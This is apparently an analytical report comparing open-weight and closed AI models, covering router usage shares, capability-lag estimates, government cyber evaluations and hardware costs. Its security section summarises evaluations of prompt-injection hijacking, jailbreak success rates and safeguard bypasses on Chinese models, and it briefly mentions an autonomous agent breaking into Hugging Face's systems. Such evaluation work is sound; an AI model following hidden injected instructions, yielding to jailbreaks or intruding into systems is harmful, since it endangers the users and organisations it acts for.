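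There may have been very few of those customers. AI Beat's *The Ghost at the Top of the Rankings* summarises an investigation by the data scientist Max Woolf, which found that 98% of Hy3's tokens were input and less than 1% of its traffic came from known apps. AI Beat takes this as a sign that one large, unnamed customer was behind the model's rank. The 98% is weak evidence, since input makes up about 99% of all agentic use on OpenRouter. The low share of traffic from known apps is stronger evidence, though some developers don't identify their software.

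If the suspicion is right, it points to another reason why shares jump. The choice model assumes many small customers whose differences average out, but a customer that sends trillions of tokens can change the ranking with a single decision.

A model's usage can keep growing after its developer raises prices. DeepSeek raised prices for its flagship models in mid-August 2026, yet its V4.1 Flash reached 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, up 60% from the week before. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this "particularly noteworthy" given the price rise. But Flash is DeepSeek's cheap line, and customers switching to it from a more expensive flagship would have produced the same surge.

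### Releases, sizes and licences

Chinese developers gained share partly because they kept releasing strong models after Meta slowed down. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 changed other companies' plans:

- Moonshot AI, Z.AI and MiniMax released Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax M2 within the year.
- Baidu, whose chief executive had been openly sceptical of open release, published its Ernie 4.5 models.
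- Tencent first built DeepSeek's model into its own products and later released more of its own.
- Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, which had only built applications, began to train and release models.

With so many developers, strong new models came out often. Tunguz finds that open-weight traffic jumps with each cluster of releases and stays at the higher level, while the leading model keeps changing.

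Frequent releases are not enough, though. Lambert and Brand note that Mistral and Google kept publishing models but did not keep pace with Qwen. Early success can also fade. A week after release, MiniMax M2.1 had four times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class, but by day 90 it had fallen below that mark.

The range of model sizes a developer offers affects which kind of share it gains. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 66 models, and in February 2026 six small ones together had 32.9 million downloads, as many as six rival developers combined. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, so a developer without small models would struggle to lead that count. DeepSeek concentrates on a few very large models and has 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters. A router's customers can use models that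 large without owning the hardware, which suits DeepSeek.

It is harder to show that licences matter. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's early success partly to a permissive licence, but Bengio and colleagues describe Llama's conditions as restrictive. The terms were looser than a closed model's but tighter than a standard open-source licence's, so the case can support either view.

Tencent released the Hy3 preview under its own community licence, and it still topped OpenRouter's ranking. The full version followed on 6 July under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification, according to Willison's *tencent/Hy3* (2026). It was also free on OpenRouter until 21 July, so a rise in use that month could have come from the licence, the price or the better model.

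A licence probably has little direct effect on a router's customers, who rent the model from a host. It matters more to the hosts and to people who publish derivatives. The preview was available through only one host, SiliconFlow, and a permissive licence makes it easier for other hosts to offer the same model and compete on price.

### Did American restrictions push China towards open weights?

Since 2022, the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such policies also encouraged Chinese developers to turn to open models. It looks at activity on the code-sharing site GitHub around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December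 2024.

Jin and colleagues count forks, which are copies of a software project that developers make in their own accounts. Around the four events, projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week from developers they associate with China and 0.012 from those they associate with the United States. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. They also compare these projects with unrelated software to rule out general changes in GitHub traffic.

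The design does not support a causal claim, mainly because the study has no data on users' locations. It assigns forks to countries by time of day, counting those through hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" period runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. It also includes the working day in India and most of Europe, and the morning in New York.

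That period covers three quarters of the day, so a worldwide rise in interest would probably add more forks during it than during the American period. This might not explain a twelvefold difference, but it makes the numbers very hard to interpret.

Other events could also have caused the increases. Stable Diffusion came out less than two weeks after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Comparison with unrelated software does not remove the effect of AI news. Forks also do not show which country's models people used, since a Chinese developer who copies Llama's code adds to the count too.

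Jin and colleagues mostly describe their result as an association, though they also call it a "consequence" of American policy. A causal link is plausible, because DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier controls, and scarce hardware gives developers good reason to build efficient models that are cheap to run. But Hugging Face's account, that companies copied DeepSeek's success, would explain the wave of releases in 2025 without any new restriction. A much better test would compare Chinese developers who depended heavily on restricted chips with those who did not.

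### Growth and replacement

Closed models' weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew about fifteenfold in the year to late November 2026, even though their share fell from 69% to 22%. If they had kept their 69% share, they would have processed about 172 trillion tokens a week instead of 55 trillion. Open-weight models did not necessarily take that 117 trillion difference from them.

Much of the work would probably not have been done if closed models had kept their share, because it would have cost more. At rough averages of $0.47 per million closed tokens and $0.05 per million open-weight tokens, OpenRouter's customers spent about $36 million in that week. Had closed models kept their share, the same number of tokens would have cost about $85 million, which only some customers would have paid.

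Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share rose to 45% by August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December, mainly because of popular closed models from the American company xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. (OpenRouter's own figure for the first week of December is 31%.) Use of the other leading models did not drop noticeably when Grok Code Fast 1 came out, so open-weight models lost share largely because total use grew.

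Some new models mainly replace an older one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival developers' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seems to have added to total use instead. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found the same mixture in earlier OpenRouter data, and noted that a new model's use typically settles within weeks. These comparisons rely only on timing, so a large customer joining in the same week could distort them.

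Reports about share often blur the distinction between losing share and losing usage. OpenRouter says that about three quarters of the share Luna and Terra gained during the discounts came from other developers, who lost a combined 5.3 percentage points. But most of the major developers processed more tokens than before. Anthropic was the exception, which fits Lisk's finding that closed models compete mainly with one another.

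Total usage is not enough to tell whether customers switched models. Suppose four customers each send a trillion tokens a week to closed models, and a year later closed and open-weight models each process four trillion tokens a week. The original customers may have stayed with closed models while four new customers chose open-weight ones, or all four original customers may have switched to open-weight models while new customers replaced them at the closed developers.

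Only records of individual accounts can distinguish customers who switched models from new customers. Lindy switched when it moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek. A company that opened its first account in October and has used only DeepSeek has not switched, but its tokens raise the open-weight share just as much.

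## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed ones but usually somewhat less capable. Recent estimates of how far they trail range from about two months to more than eight. Much of this variation comes from differences in tests and statistical methods, since evaluators have placed the same model at both ends of the range.

### Lag and score gap

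Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with score *S* on some test, and *T*(*S*) is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*. The capability lag is then

lag = *D* − *T*(*S*)

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) applied this definition to the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from about ten benchmarks. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model to score that high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so GLM-5.2 lagged by 103 days, or 3.4 months.

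By June, however, the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a score of 60. The score gap that day was nine points. If a closed developer had released a model scoring 70 the day before, the gap would have been 19 points and the lag still 3.4 months. The lag measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level that an open-weight model has now matched, but it does not predict when an open-weight model will reach 60.

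A lag measured on the day an open-weight model is released is also a low point, because it then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one.

### Three months, four months or seven

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months and 7 ECI points since January 2023. The lag has varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, and estimates from 2024 put the lag at about a year. But Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for seven weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

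In a May 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months and 8 points in score between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

The rise in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. The earlier estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch averaged over score levels for that estimate but over days for the later one.

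The 8-point gap is harder to reconcile with the four-month lag. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the combined frontier of closed and open models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about 6.9 months (8 / 14 × 12).

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's allowance for noise in the scores. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed model if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. A model that is probably still a little behind can pass this test. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

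The remaining month or so probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps, while the conversion assumes a steady climb. On 1 May 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, about 7.8 behind GPT-5.5 Pro. At the trend rate, that gap equals 6.6 months. But no closed model had scored above 151.6 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro jumped past it on 18 November 2025, so the actual lag was 5.4 months.

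When the comparison allows for noise, a model with a less certain score more easily counts as having caught up. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3 in May. By September it had narrowed to 149.4–152.6, and the same rule would probably have given a longer lag. For early 2026, six months is the better figure for the age of the closed-frontier capability that open-weight models had matched.

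### The same model on different tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), run their own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested both models on hacking tasks.

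| Lag in months | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| ECI, with no allowance for noise | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| CAISI, general capability | about 8 | 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | not given | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | at least 7 | just under 7 |

The ECI row is calculated from Epoch's September scores, and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are calculated from the release dates of the closed models CAISI found most similar to it.

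CAISI borrows its method from exam research. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times, as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

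By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own results put it level with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two estimates differ mainly because they are based on different benchmarks, as CAISI's scores show.

| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% |
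| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches or beats Opus 4.6 on the public tests but trails by 16 or 17 points on the private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to public benchmarks, or because test questions leak into the training data. Epoch cites such tuning as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short. Pooled results from 17 benchmarks show the same pattern, with lags of roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

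Tuning may not explain the whole difference. Both models score near or above 90% on the science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap between them. The private tests in the table are harder and would separate the models more even without tuning. CAISI at least chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

Z.AI made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench it scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to appear close behind. He also says it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting, and calls the models "genuinely strong".

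Evaluators can also overstate the lag if they get worse results from an open-weight model than its developer does. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt from Z.AI. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did nothing special to improve their performance.

The gap also depends on the kind of task. AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the long one. AISI cannot tell whether models stall on the long task because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

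AISI puts the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and treats it as time for defenders to prepare. Even seven months slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best closed model for cyber tasks even when it was new.

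An index can also distort comparisons over time. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 had the longest lag of any record-setting open-weight model, at 9.8 months in December 2024, compared with about three and a half months on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis figure is less reliable for that period because the index uses benchmarks that are hard for 2026 models, so early models all score near the bottom. yaroslavvb warns that the order of models there is noisy. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this by using different benchmarks for each era, such as simple mathematics and coding tests for 2022 to 2024.

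### Releases since July 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, came much closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 had a month earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead, which its officials and companies believed was six to twelve months, might have collapsed.

The ECI supports a smaller claim. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a level GPT-5.4 Pro had passed on 5 March, so K3 lagged by 4.4 months, or 4.7 if counted to 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 5.2 points, about half of GLM-5.2's 10.5-point gap. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated a lag of at least four months and more likely six.

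Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though that network has no active defenders.

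Estimates from the autumn still vary with the test:

- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months for Chinese open-weight models.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a September test of visual reasoning, in which models answer questions about photos of furniture assembly.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier.

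In the summer, AISI put the lag for cyber at four to seven months, so Barry's October estimate does not suggest that it has continued to shrink. But the two organisations use different tests, so a small change could go unnoticed.

The strongest result for an open-weight developer came from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. On these scores, the lag is the time since Opus 5.5 came out, which is at most a few months because Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July.

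Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights when Willison wrote, so it was not yet open-weight. Its score of 55 also cannot be compared with the 51 that GLM-5.2 scored in June. Artificial Analysis must have changed its scale in between, because Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June and its successor later scored only 53.

Closed models then improved further. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon an ECI of 166, slightly below Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 by 11 November. That is 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score in June, a pace of at least 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier trend.

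The difference in capability can grow even if the lag stays at four months. A four-month lag equals just under 5 points at a rate of 14 points a year, but 9 points at a rate of 27. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3 in July, writing that "the months are denser now".

### Closed models that the public cannot use

The frontier as defined here includes only publicly available models, but the best closed models are not always public. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. CAISI was able to test it alongside GLM-5.2.

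| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 57% |
| PortBench | 42% | 80% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 93% |

Including a restricted model such as Mythos Preview increases the score gap, but it changes the lag only if that model was the first to reach the open-weight model's level. GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which had been public since February, so its lag is four months whether or not Mythos Preview is included.

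Counting restricted models changes the measured lag once an open-weight model reaches the restricted model's level. Suppose a public closed model first scores 57% on ExploitBench two months after Mythos Preview, and an open-weight model does so four months later. The lag is four months if only public models count and six months if restricted models count too.

Epoch notes that closed developers withhold some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the true gap. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much, because there are no comparable scores for models that outsiders haven't tested. Adding those models to the comparison could only lengthen the lag or leave it unchanged.

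### How much does distillation help?

Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a stronger closed model's outputs, is one way for a developer to catch up cheaply. It saves much of the work of creating good training examples. But the developer can only start once the closed model is available, and can only copy its outputs.

Mowshowitz describes Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weak results in hacking. If closed models refuse to write attacks, a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to copy.

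GLM-5.2 does not fit this explanation well. CAISI found that its lag was shorter in cyber (four months) than overall (six months), the opposite of what one would expect if Z.AI had relied heavily on distillation. Z.AI may have relied on it less than Moonshot did.

Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook a more important method. Developers now improve their models largely by training them in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatically checked results. Leading American developers pay very high prices for new environments, and their followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. This would produce a lag of some months even if nobody copied a closed model's answers. In a piece about Kimi K3 in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert credits Moonshot with scaling up well-known ingredients such as data, algorithms and environments.

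Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is some evidence for Lambert's view, because copying three closed models is unlikely to produce a model that outscores all three. However, Moonshot could have combined their strengths or also copied Opus 5.5.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of distillation. That would require training the same model with and without a closed model's answers, then comparing the lags. Only the developers could run that test at full scale, and they have little reason to publish the results. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but there is no sound basis for estimating by how many months.

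### Security and political content

CAISI also tests whether Chinese models are safe to use, and those results have changed more in a year than the lag has. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones.

- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models.
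- **Jailbreaking.** A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. With a common one, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The announcement was also political. It quoted the US Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", and CAISI did the work under a presidential plan that directed it to evaluate Chinese models. This does not make the measurements wrong. However, the announcement gives ratios for hijacking and political content without the underlying rates, so "four times as many" could mean 4% against 1%, or 80% against 20%.

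CAISI has found some Chinese models more secure than others. In July 2026, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood tailored attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as American closed models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

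The July assessment did not cover political content, so the finding about party narratives applies only to the DeepSeek models of 2025.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model in that field. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which sells competing models. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

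Anthropic has a stake in that comparison, but CAISI and AISI had already found that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to develop attacks. The exact percentages matter most for people who use GLM-5.3 through a host, because anyone who runs the weights on their own servers can remove the refusals.

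## From released weights to frontier capability in use

An open-weight model may match a closed one after four months, but the capability is not yet in wide use. For that, someone has to be able to run the model, and people have to choose it and give it work that a weaker model could not do. Open-weight models' 78% share of OpenRouter's tokens is good evidence that people use them, but not of how difficult the work is.

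### Four steps

| Step | What has to happen | Data that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A developer posts the weights under a licence that permits use | Release dates, licences, file lists |
| Affordability | Someone can buy the hardware to run the model, or rent access to it | File sizes, chip prices, hosts' prices |
| Use | People run the model | Router tokens, user counts, downloads |
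| Demanding use | They run it on tasks that a weaker model would fail | Spending by type of task, individual cases |

Evidence of a later step is also evidence of the earlier ones. For example, if a host processes a trillion tokens with a model, the host evidently has the weights and customers can afford the price. The reverse isn't true, and there is less data on the later steps, which are further down the table.

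Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, the release can leave out some of the model's capabilities. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 2 August 2026 and published the weights within a week. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version handles only text, while the model on Alibaba's own service also understands images. A benchmark score from the service would therefore overstate what the downloadable version can do.

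Licences are a smaller obstacle. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) reports that 81% of this year's Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters used the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, though some recent large models have stricter terms.

### Memory and hosts

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in memory. The minimum is

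memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits, a common level of compression, each parameter takes half a byte.

| | 8 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits each | 16 gigabytes | 5.6 terabytes |
| 4 bits each | 4 gigabytes | 1.4 terabytes |

The smaller model fits on an ordinary laptop. The larger is the same size as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose files total 1.56 terabytes according to CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because Moonshot stores some of the weights more precisely. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

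Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost just under $2,500 in August 2025. Kimi K3's files would fill the memory of 49 of these cards, which would cost about $120,000, not counting the machines to house them. Real servers use fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* similarly argues that far fewer people could run a possible open-weight equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos than could download it.

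Hosts replace this large purchase with a small charge per token. A host keeps the weights in memory and serves many customers at once, whereas a private owner's machine may sit idle for most of the day. If a host charged $0.50 per million tokens, ten times the average for open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, the $120,000 would buy 240 billion tokens, enough for about 25,000 agent conversations of average length. A firm with less work than that has little reason to buy the hardware unless it needs to keep its data in-house.

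With a host, then, affordability is a minor obstacle for anyone who can pay online.

Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Closed developers cut prices too, so the decline does not prove that published weights made access cheaper.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single RTX 5090 graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One model in its data, EXAONE 4.0 32B, was released by the South Korean company LG on 15 July 2025 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. The first closed model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, which scored 52 and came out 7.3 months earlier, on 5 December 2024. Stored at 4 bits each, EXAONE's weights take up 16 gigabytes, half of the card's memory.

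Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. Frontier models were also well ahead of o1 by then. GPT-5 came out three weeks after EXAONE and scored 69.

More recent estimates of the delay are longer but rest on less data. In July 2026 the blogger solresol estimated 14 to 28 months for a gaming computer and 26 to 40 months for an ordinary office machine. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, forecasts when models at the level of Claude Fable 5 will fit on laptops, and expects such models to match it on benchmarks 6 to 12 months before they match it on real work.

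The gap between Epoch's estimate and solresol's is too large for the date alone to explain. Epoch compares benchmark scores on the best gaming card available, while solresol gives a personal best estimate that covers frontier models' features but not their dependability. For a capability that benchmarks measure well, Epoch's range is the better starting point, though it needs updating for 2026 models.

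Thompson argues in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a few big companies or countries will dominate if only big models have advanced capabilities, but that the technology will spread widely, including to poorer countries and criminals, if small models have them too. Hosting services reduce this difference because their customers can use a big model without owning the hardware.

### Most downloads are of small models

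Hugging Face published its mid-year analysis, *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, on 14 August 2026. It wrote in the announcement post, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), that "small models still dominate real-world usage". Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, while those above 100 billion account for about 1%.

theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) adds an important qualification. The 83% covers only repositories that declare a parameter count. Many do not. When Longpre and colleagues studied the Hub in 2025, the standard field gave a size for just 23.6% of models, and they had to estimate most of the others from file sizes. Small models would probably still lead if every repository declared its size, but the 83% could change by a good deal.

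An all-time total also favours old models, which are small. But even in 2026 alone, models above 70 billion parameters had only 3% of downloads.

*Hugging Face Hub analysis* (The AI Wire, 2026) found that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded and that 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. One of the leaders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is an embedding model for search engines and cannot generate text. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Its monthly average was about 50 times the total for fifteen notable new releases combined, which *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) put at 4.3 million downloads in 30 days.

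The same analysis gives a lower figure for Qwen than the 3 billion downloads reported in the press. eWeek explains that 3 billion is Alibaba's own total across all platforms, and that Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion on its site in the first seven months of 2026. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes the 3 billion as six months of downloads, but eWeek calls it cumulative, which fits the earlier counts better.

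According to Hugging Face's spring report, the mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

A few very large models can cause this. If 97 of 100 downloads are of a model with 400 million parameters and three are of DeepSeek-R1, the median is 400 million and the mean is 20.5 billion. R1 had 2.8% of downloads among new models in the year to August 2025. The mean is therefore very sensitive to the choice of sample. Longpre and colleagues' headline figure is a 17-fold rise in average size since 2020, which would imply a 2025 mean of only about 4 billion if the starting point was near the 217 million they give for the early period.

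These results weaken claims about diffusion less than they first appear to. Much of the small-model total comes from search tools and automated software, which is not evidence that frontier capability has spread. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, the most popular size is 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a third of downloads. AI World points out that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 are very popular when each user is counted only once. Hugging Face also cites a comparison of leading models in each size class, in which those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion.

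Downloads are weaker evidence of use than Hugging Face's phrase "real-world usage" implies, because most people would use a very large model through an API, and the Hub does not record API use. The August analysis does show that total downloads are almost useless as a measure of how far frontier capability has spread.

### Cheap models lead on the router

Router token counts are much better evidence of use than download counts, because each request runs the model. They also cover the large models that download counts miss. But the most used models on OpenRouter are often not the most capable.

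In June 2026, Asplund reported about 3 trillion tokens a day for DeepSeek, led by V4 Flash, the cheap version of its flagship. Z.AI had about 570 billion a day, although its GLM-5.2 was one of the strongest open-weight models that month. By autumn, the most used model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Price explains much of this. Tunguz (2026) compared prices for a mix of 90% input and 10% output tokens and found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while V4 Flash was roughly 90% cheaper. A customer who chooses a strong open-weight model may therefore save little. Light models like Flash account for much of the tenfold average price gap between closed and open-weight tokens on OpenRouter.

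A cheap model can still be impressively capable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for a third of OpenRouter's tokens for writing software, a task that only the best closed models could do reliably not long before. A fixed level of capability can spread widely even as the frontier moves ahead. According to solresol, Google's Gemma 4 31B runs on a gaming computer and is better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of 2024, so GPT-4o's level of capability is now available to anyone with such a computer. The frontier capabilities of late 2026 have not spread that far, and by the time they do, newer models will have surpassed them.

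Token counts also exaggerate how fast use is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while OpenRouter's weekly tokens grew 46-fold over a similar period. Reuse of stored text may explain part of the difference, but much of the rest is probably work that moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere or uses less computation per token.

There is little public data on the use of models for demanding tasks. The best indirect evidence is spending on programming through OpenRouter, about a third of which went to three Chinese open-weight developers by November. Customers who pay more than they have to for a model presumably think a cheaper one would do worse, though they may be wrong or may not have tested the alternatives.

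Individual cases can be more convincing. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company wanted to analyse the attack code. The AI Wire reports that leading closed models refused because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The company was using publicly released weights for difficult work, and no router recorded it. But Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because the closed models refused, so the case does not show that the task needed a model that strong.

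A direct test of whether users need a newer model's capabilities would be to rerun a sample of their real tasks on an older model and count how many fail. If hardly any do, the users did not need the newer model. Companies that switch models run tests like this for themselves, and pooling the results would show far more about how frontier capabilities spread than another year of data on token shares.

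### A usage-weighted lag

The usual capability lag describes the best open-weight model, even if hardly anyone uses it. A usage-weighted lag describes the models people do use:

*L* = *w*₁*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*ℓ*ₙ

Here *w* is a model's share of tokens and *ℓ* is the number of months it trails the closed frontier. Models at the frontier have *ℓ* = 0.

Consider an invented platform with three models:

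| Model | Share of tokens | Months behind | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap open-weight model | 60% | 9 | 5.4 |
| Best open-weight model | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
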